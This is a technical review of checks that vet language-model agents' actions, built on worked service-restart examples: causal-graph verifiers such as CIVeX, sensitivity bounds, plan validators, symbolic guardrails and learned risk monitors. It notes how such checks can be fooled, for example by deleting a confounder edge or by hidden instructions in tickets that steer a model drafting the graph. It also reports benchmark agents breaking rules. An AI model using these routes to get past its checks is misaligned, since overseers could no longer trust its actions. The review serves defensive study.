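The agent in *Causal-aware Large Language Models* corrects its causal graph by acting in the survival game Crafter. A small Llama model reads a text description of the scene and proposes arrows for the graph, such as tree → wood, which is right, and tree → stone, which is wrong. To test an arrow, the software sets up a separate copy of the game, places trees around the agent and has it chop one. If the amount of wood changes, the arrow stays. The language model then uses the corrected graph to set goals for an agent trained by reinforcement learning,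 and the cycle repeats.

| Version, after one million steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 18.9% ± 0.53 |
| Without the graph | 14.89% ± 0.75 |
| With the graph but without corrections | 14.67% ± 0.73 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 15.6% ± 1.66 |

The difference of 0.22 points is smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that an uncorrected graph is worse than none. The table does support the weaker conclusion that the model-written graph had no measurable benefit until the agent had tested it.

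The paper's formal test is wrong. Under this test, A has no effect on B if P(B | do(A)) equals P(B | A), but that equality means there is no confounding. If engineers decided whether to restart by tossing a coin, the two quantities would be equal, and the test would remove the arrow from restart to recovery even though restarts do harm. A correct test compares B when A is set to different values. The tree example is closer to this, since wood does not appear unless someone chops.

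Learning the effects of actions by trying them is harder on a live service. After a transient fault, the service recovers in 80% of cases with a restart, so an agent that restarted it and watched for a change would usually see one. But 90% of similar faults clear up without a restart, and the agent would discover the harm only by comparing the two rates. There may also be no copy of the service where the agent can experiment safely.

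### How wrong the logs could be

If nobody can vouch for the graph, an analyst can still calculate how far hidden confounding could shift the result. The most cautious method assumes nothing about the faults for which the logs lack the relevant outcome. Of all faults, 34% had a restart and recovered. The 50% without a restart might all have recovered with one, or none might have, so recovery under universal restarts lies between 34% and 84%. By the same reasoning, recovery without any restarts lies between 21% and 71%. The effect therefore lies between these limits:

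0.34 − 0.71 = −0.37 and 0.84 − 0.21 = +0.63

The interval from −37 to +63 points contains the true value, −10, but for a yes-or-no outcome such an interval is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. A check that used it would never let the agent execute an action based on logs alone.

Sensitivity analysis is a middle course that calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats it as an extension of worst-case bounds. The idea goes back to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and others defended the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the risk and smoking is harmless, some other factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found one.

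Transient faults make up 80% of the cases with a restart and 20% of the others, a difference of 60 points. The recovery rate is also 60 points higher for transient faults than for persistent ones. Confounding therefore adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 points, to the restart's true effect of −10, which gives the +26 in the logs. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) extends Cornfield's argument to differences of this kind.

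The E-value, a widely used summary, works with ratios. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the action and the outcome to explain away the whole association. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends converting a difference between two rates by dividing one by the other. Here that gives 0.68/0.42, or about 1.62, and the E-value is:

1.62 + √(1.62 × 0.62) ≈ 2.6

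The kind of fault easily exceeds this. Transient faults are 4 times as common among restarts as among the other cases. Recovery is 3 times as likely from a transient fault as from a persistent one without a restart, and 4 times as likely with a restart. A hidden cause this strong could account for all of the apparent benefit of restarting.

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) derives the bound behind the formula without restricting the form of the confounder. If a and b are the two ratios, confounding can inflate the observed ratio by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). With a = b = 4, that factor is 16/7, or about 2.3, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.62/2.3, or about 0.7. The actual ratio is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, which is within the bound and below 1, so the effect is harmful.

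An operator could build this into a check by requiring an E-value above the ratios of the strongest causes the engineers know. An engineer who knows that transient faults clear up three times as often would then see that 2.6 is too low. The calculation is easy to automate, and three of the four language models in Xiang and colleagues' study computed all 11 E-values correctly. Interpreting the values is harder. For an E-value of 3.7, two models classified hidden confounding as an unlikely explanation for the result, and the other two classified it as a possible one.

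### Clues in other variables

More detailed logs can sometimes reveal that a graph is wrong. Suppose the logs also record which of two engineers was on duty for each fault, and that this was random. The first engineer restarts the service in every transient fault and in 40% of persistent ones. The second restarts it in 60% of transient faults and never in persistent ones. Their combined totals are the same as those given earlier.

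| Engineer | Restarts | Recovered | No restart | Recovered | Recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (500 faults) | 350 | 220 (63%) | 150 | 45 (30%) | 53% |
| Second (500 faults) | 150 | 120 (80%) | 350 | 165 (47%) | 57% |

A graph that runs from engineer to restart to recovery, with no hidden cause, implies that a restart works equally well whoever orders it. In the logs, 63% of the first engineer's restarts led to recovery and 80% of the second's did, a gap of about four standard errors, so the graph must be wrong. The test doesn't identify the mistake, since the second engineer might also be better at other repairs. But it gives the operator a reason to add a hidden-confounder edge before the agent acts.

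If the engineers affect recovery only through restarts, the same table can give the right answer. The first engineer restarts the service in 70% of faults and the second in 30%, and recovery is 4 points lower under the first. Dividing −4 points by the 40-point difference in restarts gives −10 points, the true effect. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Rovai's rules allow this kind of argument, but his implementation does not include it. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 points for 1,000 faults, but it is enough for CIVeX to return REJECT.

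Using a set of candidate graphs is another partial remedy, since CIVeX withholds EXECUTE if even one candidate has the hidden-confounder edge. This works only if someone thinks of the hidden cause. If ten candidates differ in other respects but all omit it, CIVeX would approve the restart under every one of them. Graphs generated by one language model from ten different prompts could easily share the omission.

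### Graphs that go out of date or that someone alters

A graph that is correct when experts approve it can be wrong a month later. Suppose the logs record the kind of fault and the restart check works as intended. The company then installs a monitoring tool that shows engineers which faults are about to clear up, and they begin restarting the service mainly in those cases. The tool's forecast is now a confounder that is missing from the committed graph.

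Rovai lists what a deployed verifier would need: version numbers for graphs, signatures, a registry with timestamps, monitoring for changes in the adjustment variables, and revalidation after every alarm. He leaves building these to others. The monitoring he describes would not detect the new tool, because the adjustment variable here, the mix of transient and persistent faults, stays the same. Staff would have to review the graph whenever tools or procedures change.

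Comparing results with the certificate can catch some of the remaining errors, but only after the agent has acted. If the agent restarts the service at every fault, a standard test at the 5% significance level would need about 44 restarts to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the expected 68% and the actual 50%.

Deliberate changes are harder to guard against. Deleting a single hidden-confounder edge can turn EXPERIMENT into EXECUTE without changing the data, so the certificate's data fingerprint would still match. Rovai says CIVeX doesn't address false graphs, corrupted adjustment sets, outdated versions or the withdrawal of old certificates. A signature would show who approved a graph and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was right. The agent should also have no write access to the verifier's graph. If a language model drafts that graph from tickets or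 messages, a person should review the draft before signing it, because hidden instructions in them could lead the model to leave out an edge.

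## Translating a written plan into interventions

Even with a correct causal graph, an intervention check can correctly evaluate a different action from the one carried out. For example, an agent writes "restart the service", an encoder turns that sentence into variables and values, and other software runs a command. The encoder may be a person, a program or the language model itself. The causal model receives only the variables and values, so its result applies to the real action only if the sentence, the encoding and the command all describe the same change.

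*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that an intervention is an operation on a mathematical model, while an action takes place in the world. Researchers often do not state how the two are linked.

### What "restart the service" leaves open

CIVeX's action frame has an entry for the variable that the action sets. For a restart, that variable could be whether the command ran, how much memory is in use, or whether the service is up. The command is usually the safest choice because the agent controls it directly.

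The value of T also needs care, because the check compares T=1 with T=0, and "no restart" can mean two things. If nobody restarts the service, it recovers from 60% of faults. If the agent doesn't restart it but the engineers carry on as usual, they restart it in half of the faults and it recovers from 55%. Restarting at every fault therefore lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points by the first comparison and 5 by the second.

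The result of a simulation check can depend on how long each action lasts. An action in Madapathi's planner holds its variables fixed for one step. If a step is one minute and a service restart takes three, the simulated service comes back two minutes early. A buffer that can hold two minutes of requests would then be large enough in the simulation but would overflow during the real restart.

The encoder must also choose the outcome. Suppose the recovery rates given so far describe the service an hour after the fault. Five minutes after the fault, the service might be working in 55% of cases with a restart and 40% without. With enough data, CIVeX would return EXECUTE for the five-minute outcome and REJECT for the one-hour outcome. Both frames are well formed, so a format test would not show which one the user meant.

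### Commands that miss their target

Even when a plan is encoded correctly, the command may not do what the encoding describes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this for 640 edits to 224 Python files. The study fixed the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, changed the file slightly, and then applied the edit. Files often change like this after an agent reads them and before its edit arrives.

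| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly without an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation of the old code | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A one-line shift was enough to produce the 99.1%. Edits that quoted the old code exactly often failed, but safely, with an error the agent could respond to. Edits that named a function went to the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

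An intervention check would miss errors where the agent's action changes something other than what the plan intended. If an agent plans to set a timeout to 30 seconds on line 40, the check might correctly find that the new timeout helps. But if a line has since been added above that one, the edit could instead overwrite a retry limit, which the check did not evaluate.

Althoubi also built a tool that refuses an edit when its target is ambiguous. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate quotation. Before restarting a server, an agent could similarly identify it by a unique name and confirm that it is the one reporting the fault, instead of restarting "the third server on the list".

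The errors in this study were artificial. The only output from a real model was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid, so the results do not show how often agents make these mistakes. As Althoubi notes, this kind of test also cannot show whether a correctly placed edit does harm. An intervention check addresses that question but assumes the edit reaches its target.

### Actions that change several variables

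Restarting a service also logs out its users. An effect-estimation check can account for any effect this has on recovery if the logs record the same command, because past recovery rates already include that effect. The check does not measure the lost sessions themselves, since they are not the stated outcome.

A simulation check can make a wrong prediction if the encoder omits one of an action's effects. Suppose the encoder records that a restart lowers memory use to 20% but omits that it cuts the number of open sessions from 1,000 to zero. The simulation would keep all 1,000 users logged in, when in reality they would all log in again within a minute and overload a login service that can handle 400. Madapathi's planner accepts actions that set several variables, so it could predict the overload if the encoder listed both effects and the model included the login service.

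Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue to show how unlisted changes can also protect a wrong model from criticism. One researcher believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Her colleague does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. She replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She may be right, but if she can say this after every failed prediction, no experiment can count against her model.

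The paper proves that this problem is hard to avoid. It lists four rules for matching actions to interventions, each reasonable by itself. Under one of them, an action counts as an intervention if it has exactly the results predicted for that intervention. Together, the rules make the matching circular, so every model that fits the observational data passes every experiment.

Before a trial, an operator can avoid this by writing down which commands count as a restart and which other variables those commands may change. Jørgensen and colleagues think explicit rules matter more when a language model proposes experiments for a person to run, because the model and the person may not share unstated conventions.

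### Actions that shift a variable without fixing it

Many actions only push a variable up or down, whereas do(T=t) fixes it at one value. Adding a worker process, for example, might halve a queue whose length still depends on traffic. If the queue usually falls from 40 requests to 20, an encoder might write do(queue = 20). But at rush hour the real queue falls from 200 to 100. If requests time out when the queue is longer than 50, the simulation predicts no timeouts at any hour, which is wrong at rush hour, and the check does not flag the error.

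A soft intervention describes this action better. It replaces the variable's equation with a new one that can still depend on the usual causes. If w is the traffic, q the queue length and y the outcome, and nothing else confounds the queue and the outcome, the prediction is:

P(y | new rule) = Σ_w Σ_q P(y | q, w) P_new(q | w) P(w)

An ordinary intervention is the special case in which P_new gives the same value for every level of traffic. The soft version corrects the error only if someone knows the new rule, which usually requires data from earlier occasions when the team added a worker. If the logs contain such occasions, it is simpler to let T record whether the worker was added and treat the queue as an effect of T, because the agent does set T directly.

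### Several actions under one name

Suppose another service recovers from 60% of faults without a restart, 70% with a gentle restart that lets current requests finish, and 30% with a forced one. The logs record both kinds as "restart", and 90% of the logged restarts were gentle. The average recovery rate after a restart is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%. With enough data, CIVeX would find a benefit of 6 percentage points and return EXECUTE. If the agent's tool can only force a restart, the true effect is −30 points, and CIVeX would again give no warning.

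In a stylised example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a person's heart-disease score is twice their LDL cholesterol level minus their HDL cholesterol level, plus noise. A simpler model that uses only total cholesterol predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by 0.5. But the score rises by 2 if the extra unit is all LDL and falls by 1 if it is all HDL.

The theory of causal abstraction describes when a simple model can safely replace a detailed one. Most versions do not allow actions with different effects to share a name. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, relax this rule. They consider two cheap insurance plans, one under which 90% of claims succeed and one under which 10% do. They treat "choose a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two. If customers receive the better plan four times as often as the worse one,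 74% of claims succeed.

This makes the average meaningful, but an agent can rely on it only if its own actions have the same mix of versions as the data. In the restart example, the 66% is a correct average, but it does not apply to the agent's tool. Recording the two kinds of restart separately solves the problem, as does an experiment in which the agent's own tool performs the restarts.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a simple model departs from a detailed one. An operator could use the measure to decide which versions to merge, but would first need the detailed model.

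### Effects on other servers

Suppose ten servers share traffic and each runs at 85% of capacity. Restarting one sends its traffic to the other nine, which then run at about 94%. Restarting two at once pushes the other eight to 106%. If engineers had only restarted one at a time, the logs would show no overload. Two agents could then each propose a restart, and both proposals would pass the check, because Rovai's guarantee assumes that an action in one case does not affect another case.

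A randomised experiment can make this worse. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to restart each server. The restarted servers are healthy 60% of the time, as they were before, but the others have to carry extra traffic, so their rate drops to 45%. The experiment would show that restarting a server has a benefit of 15 percentage points, even though the only effect of the restarts is to harm the other servers.

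The operator can avoid this error by treating the whole group as one unit and assigning restarts group by group, though this leaves far fewer units to compare. If the logs contain simultaneous restarts, the operator can instead add a variable for the number of other servers restarting at the same time.

### Feedback within one time step

Slow responses lead users to retry, and the retries slow the service further. If the logs have one record per minute, this loop can run many times within a single record. Most of the causal models here do not allow loops within a time step, so the person drawing the graph has to leave out one of the arrows.

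Suppose that turning on detailed logging adds 10 milliseconds of delay, and each millisecond of delay causes retries that add another 0.4 milliseconds. The total delay D then satisfies D = 10 + 0.4D, which gives about 16.7 milliseconds. A model without the arrow from retries back to delay predicts 10. If the safety limit is 15 milliseconds, a simulation check using this model wrongly approves the change.

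Solving the equations together in a cyclic causal model gives 16.7, but this requires an estimate of the loop's strength. Recording data more frequently is often simpler, because it spreads the loop over several steps.

An effect-estimation check can handle this loop because the measured effect of past logging changes already includes the retries. It works less well if the loop includes the action. For example, when errors trigger restarts and restarts cause errors within the same minute, a regression mixes the two effects.

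### Effects outside the model

A restart might also delete 300 unsent invoices that the service was holding in memory. If the model has no variable for the invoices, neither kind of check will detect the loss, even with soft interventions, loops or better estimates.

The encoder could, however, compare a list of the tool's known effects with the variables in the model, then issue a warning and withhold approval if any effect has no matching variable. This check would miss any effect left off the list. The people who wrote the service may know about the invoices, but the tool's documentation may list only the process restart.

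### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Suppose a user wants fewer customers to see errors, and the encoder chooses the number of errors in the service's log as the outcome. Without a restart, 120 requests fail in the next ten minutes and the log records them all. With a restart, 170 requests fail while the service is down and can't log them, and another 30 fail afterwards and are logged. Logged errors fall from 120 to 30, but failed requests rise from 120 to 200.

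CIVeX would correctly estimate a large fall in logged errors and return EXECUTE. This could happen even with a perfect graph and a valid confidence bound. A randomised experiment would confirm the result because it would use the same faulty outcome measure.

A richer causal model helps only if it includes what the user cares about. The operator could count failed requests on the customers' side, or at least compare the log with that count occasionally. The problem is worse if the agent can name a different outcome after each refusal.

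### How accurately language models translate plans

Researchers have mostly studied translation into planning languages rather than causal queries. Planning languages are formal languages for describing actions and goals. A planning program can take a description in PDDL, the most widely used of them, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty language models and found that most struggled to turn instructions into fully correct PDDL.

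More recent results are better, at least for a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording and partly from things the game's formal description could not express.

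An accuracy of 96% per item can still be too low for a long plan. If the encoder gets each action right 96% of the time, independently of the others, it encodes a ten-action plan correctly only about 66% of the time. Real incident reports may also be harder to encode than test sentences. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), accuracy falls substantially when the text follows a template less closely.

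Results for causal models are similar. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), GPT-4 extracted causal graphs from clean descriptions with an F1 above 0.85, but accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt and on how much information in the text was irrelevant or missing. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun and Nogueira (2026) had language models write a summary of all the graphs that fit a set of correlations before answering a causal question. For one model, this raised the F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100. Most of the remaining errors disappeared when the researchers supplied correct summaries, so the models had more trouble writing the summary than using it.

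### Comparing causal expressions

Once an encoder has written a causal expression, software can test whether it means the same as another one. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for this called DoVerifier. It starts from one expression and applies every rewriting that the do-calculus and the rules of probability allow under a given graph. It repeats this with each new expression until it reaches the other expression or a step limit.

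In the restart graph, DoVerifier could show that P(Y | do(T), U) equals P(Y | T, U), because the kind of fault, U, accounts for all the confounding. It could not derive P(Y | T) from P(Y | do(T)). If an encoder wrote P(Y | T) where the plan meant P(Y | do(T)), the result would be the misleading 68%.

He and colleagues used answers to causal questions from CLadder, a benchmark with known graphs. The table shows the percentage of answers that each method accepted as correct.

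| Language model | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

DoVerifier accepted more answers because many were correct but written differently from the reference. It also scored 100% on more than 10,000 artificial pairs of expressions. All the pairs were equivalent by construction, so the test shows that the program finds true equivalences but is weak evidence that it rejects false ones. The rules it applies guard against false equivalences because they are valid if the graph is right.

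A second experiment gave the models feedback on their expressions without revealing the correct answer. Accuracy rose for all four models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 73% to 93%. He and colleagues caution that simply asking again may explain part of the gain. The four models are also small and old, and newer ones can score almost perfectly on CLadder.

A live agent has no reference answer, so an operator would have to use DoVerifier differently. The operator could have two encoders translate the same plan separately, and refer the plan to a person if their expressions are not equivalent. This would catch an encoder that confused observing with intervening. But DoVerifier does not check the expressions against the original request, so it would miss the error if both encoders chose recovery after five minutes when the user meant an hour. DoVerifier also cannot correct a wrong graph.

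### Checking the whole analysis

A language model might also write the code that estimates the effect. CIVeX avoids this by using a fixed regression, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem might need a new analysis. *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such code gives the right answer. For each of 100 artificial research problems, seven models received a description of the data and wrote a program to estimate the effect. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 50% of a reference estimate from the same data.

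Of the 700 programs, 426 ran without an error. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed verification, 40 (9.4%) because they gave a wrong estimate and 26 (6.1%) because they gave no usable estimate. The wrong estimates are the greater danger to an intervention check, because a check can stop when it has no estimate. An estimate can be far from the reference and still have the right sign, so not all wrong estimates would reverse a decision. But a check that compares the benefit with a cost also needs the size to be right. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

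These rates depend on the scoring method, which Zhang and colleagues changed three times after collecting most of the outputs. The failure rate fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. They disclose the changes and report that the models ranked in the same order under the first and last methods.

A second experiment is closer to the encoding problem. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies and committed to a design before seeing any data. The design stated which effect to estimate, what role each variable played and which groups to compare. The models then wrote code to analyze artificial data with the same structure. They recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of attempts. When the researchers replaced each model's design with the reference design and its detailed conventions, the rate rose to 51.5%.

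Among cases where a model's code ran under both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. Most of the remaining failures were therefore probably programs that did not run, which are easier to notice than programs that run correctly on the wrong design.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because Claude models helped build the reference designs and two of the nine models tested were Claude models. Without those two, recovery rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. On six pairs the researchers built later, it rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. But on the two pairs where they had fixed every convention in advance, only the Claude models improved. Some models may therefore score higher partly because they share the conventions of the models that built the reference designs.

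### Actions the agent can actually perform

A causal model allows an intervention on any variable, even if no one can carry it out. When a fault is persistent, setting its kind to "transient" in the restart model raises the chance of recovery without a restart from 30% to 90%. No tool can turn a corrupted configuration file into a brief overload, so this prediction is useless to the agent.

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield call this mismatch the intervention–feasibility gap in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*. They developed their theory mainly to decide whether someone could have prevented a bad outcome. In one example, aborting a process would have stopped an accident, but the alarm left the person too little time to do it. An intervention on the model can still set "the person aborts" to true.

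Their resource-aware models add three things to a structural causal model. Each agent has a list of variables that it controls. Each action uses a set amount of resources such as time, budget or permissions. Each action also has a gate, which tests whether the agent can take that action now, given what the agent can observe. A plan is feasible if the agent can carry out its steps in order, passing the gate and having enough resources at each step.

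Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency pause that needs approval from several people. The causal model predicts that pausing the system prevents a loss, but no single person can pause it. If three approvals are necessary, any three approvers can prevent the loss together, as long as the approval period is still open.

Before a language-model agent runs the first step of a plan, a test should confirm that the agent can complete every step. Suppose an agent plans to take a server offline, restart it and bring it back online, and each step uses up one approval. With only two approvals, the agent would complete the first two steps and leave the server offline. The plan could still pass an intervention check that assumed all three steps would happen.

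Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finding a feasible plan of limited length is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing a plan an agent has proposed is much easier, because the software only has to follow the steps and check each gate and cost.

The theory has not yet been tested in practice with agents, and it covers only models without randomness or loops. Under the theory, an agent can set each variable only once, so a plan that restarts the same service twice would need a separate variable for each restart.

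## Comparisons with other ways of checking an agent's actions

An agent's action can go wrong in several ways, and most checks test for only one. The table lists five questions an operator might want answered before an agent restarts the faulty service. The last column gives the likely result when a restart lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

| Question | Typical check | What someone has to supply | Result for the harmful restart |
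|---|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | Format test | The tool's format | Passes |
| Is it permitted? | Access rules and policies | The rules | Passes if agents may restart services |
| Are its preconditions met? | Plan validator | The preconditions and effects of each action | Passes if the service is in the required state |
| Is the predicted state safe? | Simulation check or learned risk predictor | A forward model, or labelled examples of danger | Probably passes, because no safety limit is crossed |
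| Does it cause the intended effect? | Effect-estimation check | Past data and a causal graph | Fails if the graph is right |

Only the effect-estimation check is likely to stop this restart. An operator still needs the other checks, because a restart that helps recovery may be forbidden during business hours or may interrupt a backup.

### Plan validation

A planning language describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action can run, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that puts a block on a table. The precondition is that the robot is holding the block. The effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and that the robot's hand is empty.

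A plan validator works through a proposed plan in order and updates the list of true facts after each action. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) accepts a plan only if it can parse every action, each action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches it, and the goal holds at the end.

This method is good at catching mistakes in the order of actions. In the earlier example of a main server and a standby, upgrading the standby and then restarting the main server cut the chance of a healthy service to 48.6%, although each action helped by itself. If an engineer has written that a restart requires the standby to be ready, and that an upgrade makes it not ready, a validator would reject the plan at its second step without any data or statistics.

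However, the validator treats every fact as either true or false. A basic planning language cannot express that the standby is unready 5% of the time even without an upgrade. The validator also treats an action's listed effects as its only effects. If the description of a database migration omits the loss of the foreign-key constraint, the validator will treat the constraint as still in place.

A more important difference between a planning model and a causal model is where the effects come from. An analyst who estimates the effect of a restart from logs has to deal with confounding, whereas an engineer writing a planning model simply states the effect. If the engineer has seen the service recover after most restarts, they might list "service healthy" as an effect, and the validator would then accept every plan that relies on it. Some extended planning languages attach probabilities to effects,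 but an engineer who took the probability from the logs would write 68% instead of 50%.

### Proposing plans and verifying them

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs, called critics, test them. "Hard" critics test whether a plan is correct, for example with the plan validator VAL, and "soft" critics assess matters such as style. A controller combines the problems the critics report into a new prompt, and the language model tries again. The system releases a plan only when it passes every hard critic. People help build the critics' models once per domain and help clarify each new problem, but they don't take part in the loop.

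CIVeX and Madapathi's planner use the same division of labour, with a causal model as the critic. Generating candidates and testing them is an older idea, and Kambhampati and colleagues point to similar loops in systems for mathematics.

With VAL as the critic, the language model solved 82% of tasks within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, a standard block-stacking puzzle, and 70% of tasks in a delivery domain. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because it seldom suggested a plan worth correcting. A verifier can reject bad plans, but the language model still has to propose a good one.

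Language models of that period were poor verifiers. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers and then gave wrong ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that an external verifier improved results. Letting the model make many guesses and having the verifier pick a correct one worked just as well as giving the model detailed criticism.

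Letting a model submit plans until one passes is safe with an exact validator, which never accepts an invalid plan. An effect-estimation check can pass a harmful action by mistake, and each extra attempt makes this more likely.

Newer language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports results on 360 new tasks, some of which needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program and none for GPT-3.5. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

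Even so, Gemini gave no valid plan for 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. Better planning should leave fewer missing preconditions for a check to catch, but it does not help with the harmful restart, because even a perfect planner will recommend the restart if it works from a wrong description of it.

### Rules enforced by software

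Many harmful actions break a rule that ordinary program code can test. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such code a symbolic guardrail. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, a guardrail can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

One study reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit safety rules and 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The study also examined 126 rules for three agents: an airline service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the rules, or 74%, and all but five of those 93 needed only simple tests. The other 33 rules concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, set procedures, and matters of common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked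 for compensation.

The next table shows what happened when the agents knew the rules but no code enforced them, and how many tasks they completed before and after the researchers added guardrails.

| Agent and language model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
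| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the code blocks every call that would break one. The completion rates are more informative, since many people expect guardrails to get in an agent's way. The gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the agents did better because each blocked call returned an error message explaining the problem, so the agent could try something else.

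The rules for the medical agent came from a language model, so the 74% may not carry over to a hospital's own rules. None of the guardrails estimates what an action will achieve. For example, a rule can ensure that only authorised agents restart a service, but it can't show whether restarting helps.

Causal checks and rules can work together. Once an effect estimate has shown that restarts harm a particular service, the operator can add a rule against them, so the agent's later calls need no statistical analysis. The rule needs a review date because effects change, as they did in Microsoft's experiment on input/output timeouts.

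Nguyen's *VerAct* also has a language model propose actions and a symbolic verifier check them against constraints such as medication limits, spending thresholds and operational prerequisites. Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints, compared with 15.4% success for guardrails based on generated code. When language models verified the actions, performance fell by 41%, mostly because they got the timing of events or the arithmetic wrong.

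A verifier that correctly enforces every constraint will have no violations by design, as with Hong and colleagues' guardrails. The 80.1% figure shows that an agent can still do most of its work under such strict checks. But a dose below the legal limit can still be the wrong treatment, and checking only whether doses stay within limits would not reveal this.

### Learned predictors of risk

It is hard to write rules for dangers that build up over several harmless-looking steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. *DreamGuard*, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), learns to recognise such sequences from labelled examples.

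DreamGuard keeps a compact numerical summary of everything the agent has done. For each proposed action, it predicts the next summary and computes two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. In training, the target for the second score is highest at the dangerous step and the step before it, and lower for earlier steps. DreamGuard smooths the second score over time, combines it with the first, and returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK. A call takes about 25 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before every action.

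The developers set the thresholds using safe runs. They record the highest combined score in each run and set the HOLD threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of these scores. This procedure limits false alarms but not the share of dangerous actions that get through. CIVeX's 5% limit applies to harmful executions.

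The limit on false alarms also applies only to runs that resemble the calibration data. Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
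| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, in which case 3.7% would be a single false alarm. On the other benchmarks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the guardrails tested. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating it with data from each new setting.

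DreamGuard predicts consequences but has no causal graph, and its training labels mark security hazards such as leaked data. It would probably classify a restart that slightly lowers the chance of recovery as a routine operation. To catch such a restart, a developer would need labels that record its effect, but labels based on whether the service recovered would reintroduce the confounding. An operator with no data on effects may still prefer a predictor like DreamGuard for known types of attack.

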